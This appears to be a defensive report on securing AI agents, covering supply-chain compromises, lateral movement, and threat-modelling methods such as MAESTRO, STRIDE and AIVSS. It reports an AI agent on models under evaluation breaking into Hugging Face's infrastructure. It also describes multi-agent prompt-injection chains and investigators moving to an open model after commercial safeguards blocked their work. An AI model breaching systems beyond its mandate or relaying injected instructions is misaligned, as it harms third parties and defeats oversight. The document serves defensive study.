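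Other attackers have produced valid attestations. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of one package published in August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another such package in September. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* recommends an optional setting that ties publishing to a named release environment. Maintainers must also restrict which branches can use that environment.

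An attestation is therefore good evidence that nobody swapped the file after the build, but weak evidence that no intruder started the build. npm also can't provide one for a package with a private source repository, according to GitHub (2025). A signature from the package's author would add a separate check, but GitHub has long declined to require one for fear of deterring contributors, according to InfoQ (2026). npm's strongest controls, including approval before release, remain optional.

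An agent's bill of materials has to cover more than software packages. The manufacturer's list should include the invoice model's weight file and base model, the standing instructions, each skill, and each MCP server with its tool descriptions. The framework can hash every item it stores locally and stop if one changes unexpectedly.

Remote services are harder to record in a bill of materials. The manufacturer can hash the tool descriptions that an MCP server sends, but not the program running on someone else's machine. Similarly, the provider of a commercial model may change it without changing its name, so the bill can list only the version the provider reports and the date the manufacturer last tested the model.

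### Plugin4Shell and a reused repository name

Controls can also fail because software implements them incorrectly. Plugin marketplaces often pin a reviewed plugin to the hash of one commit. In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code while the pin still appeared correct.

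The missing check is a comparison:

install only if hash of the commit received = pinned hash

Marketplaces couldn't fully solve the problem, because the agent makes this comparison on the user's machine. With automatic updates on, the malicious code could arrive without the user clicking anything. The attacker needed control of a repository behind a plugin the victim had installed, so AIR's reference to millions of affected agents describes possible exposure. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) lists fixes in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI, which Google had discontinued, wasn't going to get one.

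The npm flaw that Bloom disclosed in October concerned trusted publishing, which Cline had adopted after its incident. Under this system, a maintainer specifies on npm which repository may publish a package, and GitHub gives the build job a credential that lasts only minutes. This credential replaces the kind of long-lived token that Cline failed to revoke.

But npm identified the repository by its name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could claim the old name and publish the package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom tested this on its own package and that the resulting release carried a valid attestation. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined monthly downloads.

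GitHub already gave each repository a permanent number and included it in the credential, but npm didn't check the number until the repository had published successfully once. Only repositories that had never published the package were therefore exposed, as The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains. The new rule cancels a publishing arrangement after 48 hours unless a first release has tied it to the permanent number. GitHub announced the change on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. Nobody knows whether attackers had used the flaw.

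GitHub already knew about this problem. In April, GitHub (2026) had added permanent ID numbers to the default identity in its cloud login tokens for new repositories, because anyone who took over an old name could otherwise access the previous owner's cloud resources.

### Recovering from a bad release

Suppose the manufacturer learns on Monday that its spreadsheet package was malicious for eight hours on Friday. The company first has to find out who installed the package. The bill of materials shows which systems should contain it, but the company also needs installation records from build machines and employees' computers. A container that ran on Friday may no longer exist, and an agent may have installed the package for a one-off task without it being listed in any bill of materials. If the company downloads all packages through its own server, that server's log can show the downloads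 in both cases.

The company should disconnect the affected machines before replacing any credentials, or the malicious code may steal the new ones too. It then has to revoke every credential the package could have read, even if there is no evidence of theft. For the purchasing agent, these could include the payment token, the mailbox token and the API key for the model provider. GitHub now lets companies revoke all of a user's GitHub credentials at once, but not those issued by other services.

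Cline relied on a management page that showed no active npm tokens, although the exposed one still worked. Cline's new procedure requires staff to test the revocation or match the credential's fingerprint. The manufacturer can test its own revocation by sending a harmless request with the old payment token and confirming that the payment system refuses it.

OSV (2026) advises Cline users to update and then look for OpenClaw, because the update doesn't remove it. Those steps were enough because OpenClaw was a known, harmless addition. If a script that could have changed anything has run, the manufacturer should erase the affected machines and rebuild them from reviewed source code and packages with known hashes. It should also discard old build caches, or the rebuild may restore the attacker's files.

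The agent's memory and settings need the same rollback as after a malicious skill, because restoring a backup may copy the attacker's changes to the new machine. The settings to check include MCP server addresses and coding agents' instruction files. Cline audited every release it had published since adding the triage agent. The manufacturer would similarly check every payment since Friday, and every change to the supplier register, against the original orders and bank letters.

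## Lateral movement between layers and between agents

The malicious spreadsheet package gives an attacker control of the quote-comparison script, which can't make payments. To steal money, the attacker has to move from the script to something that can.

An attacker can move through infrastructure by collecting credentials from one system and using them to sign in to the next. An attacker can also move through messages, when one agent takes another agent's output as an instruction and uses its own access to carry it out. This is less reliable than a stolen credential, which works until someone revokes it, because the receiving model has to follow the message. But the attacker doesn't have to steal anything, and the agents' sign-ins look normal.

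### What an intruder can reach

A graph can represent both routes. Each part of the system is a node, and an edge u → v means that whoever controls u can affect v by running code on it, using an account there or feeding it text. The edges are permissions, including some that nobody meant to grant. This is a simplified graph for the purchasing agent:

| From | To | What creates the edge |
|---|---|---|
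| Quote-comparison script | Purchasing agent | They share a container, so the script can read the agent's tokens |
| Quote-comparison script | Log | The framework records the script's error messages |
| Purchasing agent | Memory, mailbox, accounts system, payment system, log | The agent's own credentials |
| Log | Support agent | This agent reads error messages and fixes faults for the engineers |
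| Support agent | Orchestrator | It may restart and replace containers |
| Orchestrator | Purchasing agent, invoice model server, gateway | It controls the containers they run in |

To find everything an intruder can reach from the script, start with R₀ = {script} and repeat this step until the set stops growing:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {v : u → v for some u in Rₖ}

The first step brings the purchasing agent and the log within reach. The second adds the memory, mailbox, accounts system, payment system and support agent. The third adds the orchestrator, and the fourth adds the invoice model server and the gateway, the last of the ten other parts.

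The manufacturer can remove the edge from the script to the purchasing agent by running the script in its own microVM. It can remove the edge from the log to the support agent by passing on fixed error codes instead of the full messages.

| Edges removed | Parts reachable from the script | Payment system reachable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 10 | Yes |
| Script → purchasing agent | All 10 | Yes, through the log |
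| Log → support agent | 6: purchasing agent, log, memory, mailbox, accounts system, payment system | Yes, through the agent's tokens |
| Both | 1: log | No |

With only the microVM in place, the script can still write a misleading error message. If the support agent follows it, the attacker can replace the purchasing agent's container and use its payment token. The microVM makes the theft harder because the attacker has to fool a model, but the attacker can still reach the same parts of the system.

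The result also depends on where the attack starts. If a supplier's email hijacks the purchasing agent, the attack starts one step further in and can still reach the memory, mailbox, accounts system, payment system and log, even with both edges removed. Stopping it requires a limit on the payment edge itself, such as the rule about the supplier register.

Chu offers a theorem that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. The example is consistent with this, since a microVM can't recognise a hostile sentence in a log. But a control can block an attack's path without detecting the attack, so a company doesn't need a perfect detector at every layer.

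### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that users upload. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder used a malicious dataset in July 2026 to run code on one of the machines that do this work. The intruder then took over the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved over a weekend into several internal clusters, each a group of servers managed by one orchestrator.

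The intruder turned out to be an agent running on OpenAI models that were under evaluation, as Stokel-Walker reported in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Credentials did more than software flaws to spread the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a longer account that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The worst weakness was a shared system credential. A set-up error had given it administrator rights over several clusters. The intruder also found a key for signing identity tokens, which let it issue valid tokens. It reached 181 devices through the company's private network, using another key it had found. In a reachability graph, the shared credential would have had an edge to each of those clusters, and correcting its permissions would have removed those edges.

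Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, including preparation on other systems. The intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure, according to a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face says it detected the intruder because the language model that sorts its security alerts connected several of them. But according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several monitoring tools raised alerts during the attack, and nothing combined them or raised their priority in time. AI-assisted detection found the intruder only after it had gained administrator rights.

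Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

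| Part of Hugging Face | What the investigation found |
|---|---|
| Customer content | The intruder accessed five datasets, apparently containing challenges and solutions from hacking tests |
| Customer records | It read operational data about search queries |
| Dataset server's database | It read the database but didn't change it |
| Source code | It had write access, but a review found no unauthorised changes |
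| Other public models, datasets and apps | Not affected |
| Published packages and container images | They matched the expected hashes |

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against reading too much into such findings. Logs that show no bulk extraction don't prove that nothing left. The account comes from the victim, and noze notes that no independent forensic report had confirmed it. Still, the account is unusually detailed, which makes it easier to check.

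Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the exposed credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and, according to noze, blocked programs in containers from reaching the cloud metadata service. A serious alert now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

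In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. It was working under Anthropic's programme for reporting vulnerabilities. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party business software, not through Claude. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. Neither company has named the vendors or the flaws.

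Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of its sales, HR and IT systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) adds that these held some business contacts of customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic says that Cathedral didn't reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off access the same day. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendor had confirmed a fix. A spokesperson says the company has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws (Tangermann, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, 2026).

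In its draft report, Cathedral argues the test showed that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, broke some of the programme's rules and didn't disclose all of its activity. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

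The 12-hour figure excludes the several days that Anthropic says Cathedral first spent failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The untouched weights are also weaker evidence of good separation than they seem, because if Cathedral deliberately limited what it accessed, nobody learned how far a criminal could have gone. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for The Washington Post. According to 凤凰网, he thinks the researchers found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its outside vendors better.

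For the manufacturer, this means drawing an edge for every outside product connected to its mailbox or accounts system, including those unrelated to the agent.

### Instructions that spread between agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attack can spread between agents through the messages they exchange. The paper simulated up to one million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images. The agents chatted in random pairs and kept the images they received in memory. The researchers put one adversarial image into one agent's memory. The image made agents misbehave and pass it on, and it spread to almost all of them without further intervention.

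A simple model shows why such spread is so fast. Let c be the share of infected agents. In each round, half of the infected agents are senders, and a sender's partner is clean with probability 1 − c. If the image takes hold with probability β and a share γ of infected agents recovers each round, then:

next c = c + (β/2) c (1 − c) − γc

When the infected share c is small, it multiplies by about 1 + β/2 − γ per round. With β = 1 and no recovery, the number of infected agents at first grows by half each round, and an infection that starts in one agent in a million reaches more than half of them in 34 rounds. If γ is at least β/2, the infection dies out. A defence can therefore let some transmissions through if agents lose the image fast enough.

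Few companies run anything like this network. The purchasing agent exchanges messages with two suppliers' agents rather than random partners, and a newer model might ignore the image. The nearest real equivalent is probably an open network such as Moltbook, where agents read posts from strangers. *Agent Smith* is good evidence that self-spreading attacks are possible, but it shows little about how quickly they would spread in a typical office.

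*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested systems in which a coordinating agent assigns work to specialists. One specialist reads a hostile web page or file and reports back. The coordinator treats the report as information about the task and asks another specialist to run the attacker's code. The attack could succeed even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection, because each received a plausible request from another agent.

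In November 2025, the security company AppOmni found a similar path in ServiceNow's commercial software for handling support requests and other office work. By default, the software's agents could discover and enlist one another. A person with few access rights could leave instructions in a record. When a more privileged employee asked an agent to process that record, the agent could recruit a more powerful one to copy or change data. The agents ran with the rights of the employee who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the instructions. ServiceNow replied that the product was working as intended, and it clarified its documentation.

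This is another confused deputy problem, with an extra agent in the middle. AppOmni's demonstration shows that the path existed in a real product, but not how often an attack would work.

Spread rates for deployed systems are hard to find. Chu's survey presents the takeover of a whole company's agents through one compromised agent as a production incident, but describes only what such an agent could do. Only nine of the survey's 144 classifications are for attacks on coordination, ecosystem and governance that build up over many sessions or have no single moment of attack.

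A longer chain of agents gives some protection against a malicious message, but less if the agents are built on the same model. If each of three agents independently had a 10% chance of following the message, the chance that all three would follow it would be 0.1%. With a shared model, a message that fools the first agent will probably fool the others, so the overall chance could be close to 10%.

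### Breaking the paths

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them. At the manufacturer, the invoice model server needs to answer the purchasing agent but never needs to contact the payment system or the orchestrator. Segmentation wouldn't stop a hostile message on an allowed connection, such as the one the support agent needs for receiving error reports.

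Giving each agent and task separate credentials reduces the number of systems an attacker can reach with any stolen credential. The manufacturer should also look for old shared accounts with administrator rights, like the one at Hugging Face. noze suggests asking which accounts have these rights and why.

Typed messages replace free text between agents with a fixed set of fields. A supplier's agent could send a part number from the catalogue, a whole-number quantity, a price and a date, and the framework would reject anything else, including an instruction such as "ask the support agent to restart the server". The agent can still send a false price, and a single free-text field for comments would let instructions through again. Typed messages therefore suit orders and error codes better than negotiations, which are harder to fit into fixed fields.

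Delegation limits set which agents may enlist which others and how many times a task may be passed on. If every agent can delegate to three others, a limit of two steps allows at most 12 further agents (3 + 9), while a limit of five allows 363. AppOmni also advised ServiceNow's customers to divide agents into separate teams and require human supervision of the powerful ones. For the manufacturer, the simplest rule is to bar any agent that reads outside text from enlisting the support agent.

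Decoy credentials help detect an intruder who is already inside. The company leaves a realistic but useless token beside the real ones. No honest program uses it, so any attempt to sign in with it is a strong sign of theft. If an intruder tries the payment token and d decoys in random order, the chance of reaching the payment token before any decoy is:

1 / (d + 1)

With four decoys, an intruder who picks a token at random has a 20% chance of choosing the real one. An intruder who can tell the decoys apart, or who knows which token makes payments, has a better chance. Decoys also do nothing against a hijacked agent that uses its own token normally.

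Elastic, a security company, recommends watching for the collection and reuse of credentials and for unusual network destinations, even when an approved agent is responsible. Elastic sells tools that do this, and it demonstrated them on a replay with mock data, not on Hugging Face's records. The advice is still sound, because an attacker has to use a stolen credential to benefit from it, which gives defenders a chance to detect the theft.

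### Revoking access quickly

As after a bad release, the manufacturer should disconnect a compromised server before revoking the credentials it could read. It then has to use the graph to trace everything else the intruder reached and revoke access there too. At Hugging Face, revoking the stolen tokens without also replacing the signing key would not have been enough.

Some of the credentials may belong to other organisations. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them, which was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. The manufacturer needs a contact at each supplier and software vendor who can confirm within minutes whether a strange request is genuine.

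### Response times against machine-speed attacks

The busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 recorded actions, or about one every 11 seconds. At that rate, a security team that takes ten minutes to respond has about 50 actions to deal with, and one that takes eight hours has more than 2,500.

The number of actions overstates the agent's progress, because the agent often repeated steps that had already worked or sent commands that made no sense. The time between important steps is a better measure. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts the time from the first foothold to full control of the servers at 4 hours and 53 minutes. According to noze, the intruder had that control at 19:53 UTC on Saturday and administrator rights over several clusters at 22:43. If both sources are referring to the same event, the intruder went from the first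 foothold to those administrator rights in less than eight hours. The last recorded action came more than 39 hours after that, on Monday afternoon.

Someone could therefore still have stopped this intruder by acting on the alerts on Saturday evening, but the attack moved quickly and the team wasn't watching at the weekend. A future attacker may need far less than eight hours, and a thief with a payment token needs only seconds.

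The manufacturer's software should automatically suspend the payment token when someone uses a decoy, when the agent contacts an unlisted address or when the agent's log stops. An employee can decide about everything else, including whether to shut down the whole agent. An attacker could set off false alarms to halt purchasing, so staff need a way to place urgent orders by hand.

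## Finding and ranking the threats to a whole system

The manufacturer could build many controls besides automatically suspending the payment token, but it can't build them all at once. To choose among them, it needs a list of threats to the whole purchasing agent, a way to rank those threats, and some idea of which controls would still work if another failed.

### MAESTRO's six steps

Huang sets out a six-step procedure for MAESTRO. For the purchasing agent, it could go like this:

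1. **Decompose the system.** The team assigns each part to one of the seven layers and writes down what the agent may do.
2. **List threats by layer.** It goes through the standard threats for each layer and keeps those that fit. The manufacturer doesn't train its main model, for example, so it can't filter that model's training data, but it can protect the agent's memory.
3. **Look for threats that cross layers.** Besides supply-chain compromise and lateral movement, Huang lists privilege escalation, data leakage from one layer through another, and a misdirected goal that spreads between agents.
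4. **Rate each threat** by likelihood and impact.
5. **Plan controls** for the threats with the highest ratings.
6. **Build the controls and monitor the system**, updating the list as the agent changes.

Huang calls for a risk matrix but leaves the scale to the user. A more detailed ten-phase version, *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, rates severity from low to critical and likelihood from unlikely to very likely. The table converts both scales to numbers from 1 to 4, and its ratings are illustrative.

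| Threat | Layers involved | Severity × likelihood | Planned control | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false bank account from an email enters memory and misdirects a payment | 7 (email), 2 (memory), 7 (payment) | 4 × 3 = 12 | Payments take account numbers only from the supplier register | Payment calls with any other number |
| An update to the quote-comparison skill steals the payment token | 7 (skill), 4 (container), 6 (token) | 4 × 2 = 8 | Run the script in its own microVM | Connections to unlisted addresses |
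| An altered scan makes the model misread an account number | 1 (model), 7 (payment) | 4 × 1 = 4 | The same register check | Invoices that don't match the register |
| The log exposes confidential prices | 2 (stored quotes), 5 (log) | 2 × 2 = 4 | Redact prices and restrict access | Who reads the log |

Step 3 matters most for the first row. A team that stopped at step 2 might list poisoned memory under layer 2 and tool misuse under layer 7 without noticing that one leads to the other.

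The ten-phase version also gives a formula for deciding which control to build first:

priority = (severity × likelihood × implementation gap) / cost

Suppose none of the controls exists yet, so every gap is 3. The register check and the log redaction each have a cost rating of 1, and the microVM has a cost rating of 3. The first threat then scores 36, the altered scan and the exposed log 12 each, and the stolen token 8. The team would redact the log before isolating the skill in a microVM, although it rated the token theft twice as high. That order is sensible if redaction takes an afternoon. But a team that always takes the top item on the list could put off the microVM indefinitely, because new low-cost tasks will keep ranking above it.

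The same process flags any threat covered by only one control, and calls for at least one control to prevent each serious threat and one to detect it. In the table, preventing the false account and the altered scan depends on the supplier register in both cases, so anyone who can change the register can defeat both defences.

### What a control can detect

When choosing controls in step 5, the team has to ask what each one can observe. The theorem by Chu about controls at different layers has a short proof. Let Xᵢ be the data at layer i, and let d be a detector that reads only Xᵢ. Suppose an attack changes the data at another layer, Xⱼ, and leaves everything else as it was. Then Xᵢ has the same probability distribution with the attack as without it, and since the detector's output depends only on Xᵢ:

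Pr(d raises an alert | attack) = Pr(d raises an alert | no attack)

A detector that gives a false alarm on 1% of normal days would therefore flag only 1% of days with an attack, which makes it useless against that attack.

Chu's formal proof is correct, but it assumes almost all of its conclusion. The short version in the main text argues that an attack on one layer leaves the others unchanged because the layers hold different kinds of data. That doesn't follow, since a false memory note can change the next payment call even though the two are different kinds of data. The formal version in the appendix fixes this by making it an explicit condition that the other layers are unchanged.

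Few harmful attacks meet that condition for long. Suppose an agent's memory contains a false account number, and a checker reads only payment calls. The checker can't detect the number until the agent uses it in a payment call, but it can then stop the call because the number isn't in the register. An attack that never changed anything outside the memory couldn't move any money. Chu's three examples of dangerous attack chains each cross at least two trust boundaries, and Chu acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover attacks whose payload spans layers.

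The theorem is a better guide when the attack leaves only faint traces. If the planted note says only that a certain supplier is reliable, each resulting order will look normal, and a checker that reads one call at a time will catch almost none of them. The manufacturer would need a control that reads both the memory and the orders.

Chu proposes a log format that would make such controls easier to build. For each step, the agent's software would record which memory entries and tool outputs the model had read, how far to trust each output, who authorised the action, and whether anyone could reverse it. With that record, a monitoring program could connect a payment to the note and the note to the email. Chu says that nobody has yet validated the format.

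### Ratings with little evidence behind them

For step 4, the team needs evidence about how likely each attack is, and researchers have studied some kinds far more than others. Chu's survey sorted its 116 papers by layer and by the delay between planting an attack and its effect. Only nine of the 144 resulting classifications (6.3%) concern slow attacks on the coordination, ecosystem and governance layers, including attacks that lie dormant until a trigger appears. These attacks take up six of the survey's 28 categories, so an even spread would have put about 31 classifications there.

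Chu sorted all the papers alone, and nobody checked how often a second reader would agree. Chu also placed ambiguous papers in the lower layer and the faster category, which tends to leave fewer papers in the categories the survey describes as neglected. However, reclassifying the eight least certain papers changed the count by at most two, and the share stayed below 9% when the data were randomly changed. Those tests can't rule out a consistent bias in how Chu read the papers. The search also left out most conference talks, company advisories and security-test reports, where many supply-chain attacks are first reported.

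A separate review by Baek and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Most of the evidence in the 22 experimental studies they selected concerned attacks through prompts, memory and tools, usually on a single agent.

The manufacturer should therefore not rate a slow attack as unlikely just because it can't find an experiment on it. It could mark the likelihood as unknown and rank the threat by severity until better evidence appears.

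### Barriers that fail together

Suppose a fraudster has to get past three barriers to steal a payment. The agent's model acts on a hostile email with probability 0.05. The fraudster gets a false account into the supplier register with probability 0.2. The employee who approves the payment misses the change with probability 0.1. These figures are illustrative.

If the barriers fail independently, one attempt succeeds with probability:

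0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001

The chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

If the register and the approval screen accept the same employee's sign-in, a thief who steals it can both change the register and approve the payment. The third barrier then fails whenever the second does, so one attempt succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.01.

| Attempts | Three independent barriers | One credential defeats the second and third |
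|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | Over 99.9% |

The company still nominally has three barriers, but the third does nothing to stop this thief. Giving the approver a separate sign-in would cut the chance that a single attempt succeeds to a tenth of its current level, while buying a model on which half as many malicious emails work would only halve that chance.

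These totals assume that each attempt is independent of the others. Suppose instead that the credential is either stolen or safe for the whole campaign, with a 20% chance that it is stolen. The fraudster's overall chance of success then can't exceed 20%, however many emails they send. The arithmetic is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting losses.

For each pair of controls, the team should look for a single event that would disable both, such as the theft of a shared credential. A break-in to one server can disable both controls if they run on it, and text that manipulates a purchasing agent may also manipulate a guard agent built on the same model. Two checks that rely on the same data can also both fail if that data is wrong. An approver who compares a payment only with the supplier register will approve a false account that is already in it. Comparing new accounts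 with the supplier's original bank letter avoids this problem, unless the fraudster also sent the letter.

### What an AIVSS score hides

Companies with long lists of weaknesses often rank them by a numerical score. For ordinary software they use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. OWASP has adapted it for agents in its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026. The formula is:

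AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

- B is the flaw's ordinary CVSS score.
- F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include the agent's autonomy, the power of its tools and how long it keeps memories.
- T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical.
- M ranges from 1 for weak or missing controls to 0.67 for strong ones.

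In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the document store of a public-relations agent, which then leaks internal data. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, the factors add up to 7.5, and there are no effective controls:

5.8 + (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9

The agent's abilities have raised a medium-severity flaw to the top of the "high" band. When these abilities cause most of the risk, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory or limiting its tools, because patching the underlying flaw would reduce the risk less.

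The method is not precise enough to justify the decimal places in its scores. OWASP warns users not to average the scores or treat differences within a band as meaningful. But a small judgment can also change which band a threat falls in. Another example, in which an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals, scores 7.1, which is high. It gets a full point for self-modification, although the assistant arguably fits OWASP's half-point description, an agent that can change only its own instructions or settings. Half a point would lower the score to 6.7, which is medium.

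The scores also do little to separate serious threats. Seven of OWASP's ten examples are rated critical and the other three high. OWASP's contributors ranked the risks differently in a December 2025 survey. They put manipulation of an agent's goals near the top, but the example of that risk has the lowest score of the ten. Part of the mismatch arises because the survey ranked a whole class of risk, while the score covers a single, fairly mild scenario.

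Strong controls can lower a score by at most a third. If the public-relations company made the poisoning practically impossible, the score would still be 5.9. OWASP justifies this limit by saying that agents behave unpredictably, and it calls the figure provisional. The manufacturer could therefore barely tell from the score whether a rule blocks all false accounts or only most of them.

An AIVSS score also rates one weakness at a time, so it can't show that two controls share a credential, and it doesn't include the €20,000 payment limit or the number of payments the agent makes. The score can help a team sort a long list of weaknesses quickly, but the team should record the ten factor scores as well as the total, because the factor scores show which of the agent's abilities to restrict. OWASP is developing a companion method based on decision trees, which would lead to an action instead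 of a number.

### Extending STRIDE or switching to MAESTRO

Security teams had methods for finding threats long before MAESTRO. The best known is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed in the 1990s. Teams use it to check whether an attacker could pretend to be someone else (spoofing), change data (tampering), deny having taken an action (repudiation), read secrets (information disclosure), stop a service (denial of service) or gain extra rights (elevation of privilege). Huang considers it a good starting point but objects that it does not cover adversarial examples, poisoned training data or interactions between agents.

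*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) provides a rare measurement of how many known threats an automated tool finds. Its researchers first used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents. They then ran an automated STRIDE tool five times on a description of the protocol, without giving it the catalogue. The tool found 32 of the 48 threats (67%) at least partly.

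The missing third supports Huang's objection, but the comparison is biased towards MAESTRO. The catalogue came from MAESTRO, so it contains only threats that MAESTRO had already identified. A language model determined which threats matched, and an automated tool may find fewer threats than an experienced analyst using STRIDE.

*Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a computer network and argues that older methods can't trace a threat through memory, planning and tools. The case study shows that MAESTRO is usable on a working design, but not that it finds more threats than another method would.

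Other researchers extend STRIDE. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six categories but broadens their meaning, so that tampering includes contaminated training data and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaks. Analysts using it map how data moves through the system, apply the categories at each trust boundary, draw the possible attack paths and choose controls by risk score. *ASTRIDE* (2025) extends STRIDE to agents and automates much of the analysis with AI models. Extending STRIDE has the advantage that many developers already know its six categories. However, *Beyond the Mandate* found no public materials for reproducing either method's analyses.

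*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, recommends using both STRIDE and MAESTRO and demonstrates them on an agent that books flights. In the simplest version, the agent only looks up information in an internal database. The threats are nearly the same as for an ordinary program, so STRIDE is enough. The article turns to MAESTRO once the agent also deals with outside vendors and approval systems. In its example, one vendor moves part of the ticket price into fees so that its flight appears to be the cheapest. A bearing supplier could do the same with delivery charges.

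The article also shows that the layers are hard to apply consistently. It first puts an agent with too many permissions under layer 6, security and compliance, but later treats the agent's excessive access to an approval database as a layer 4 problem. This inconsistency does little harm if the team uses the layers to find threats and assigns each control to a named person. It would matter more if separate teams were responsible for separate layers, because each team might leave the permissions to another.

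A better test of these methods would be to give several teams the same agent, have each team use a different method, and later compare their lists of threats with the attacks that occurred. Until someone runs such a test, the case for MAESTRO rests mainly on argument and individual examples. The manufacturer can reasonably ask STRIDE's six questions about every connection in its system, then use MAESTRO's lists to look for threats those questions miss.

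### Official guidance in 2026

The main government guidance on agents as a whole is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. According to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, it covers both attacks on agents and risks from the agents' own behaviour. NIST's September guidelines are narrower and deal with access tokens.

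The six agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. Until security practices and tests mature, organisations should put resilience, reversibility and damage containment ahead of efficiency. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, adds that organisations should start with lower-risk tasks and expand gradually. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, because simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

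The manufacturer may need only an ordinary program for some regular orders, such as one that reorders bearings when stock runs low. Where an agent is worthwhile, it could start by comparing quotes and drafting orders for an employee to send. Later it could place orders with approved suppliers, since the company can usually cancel an order. It should make payments only in the last stage, with a delay before the money leaves, because a completed transfer is hard to reverse. OWASP recommends a new assessment whenever a company adds a tool, model, memory store or outside connection, so the team should repeat the six steps before each stage.
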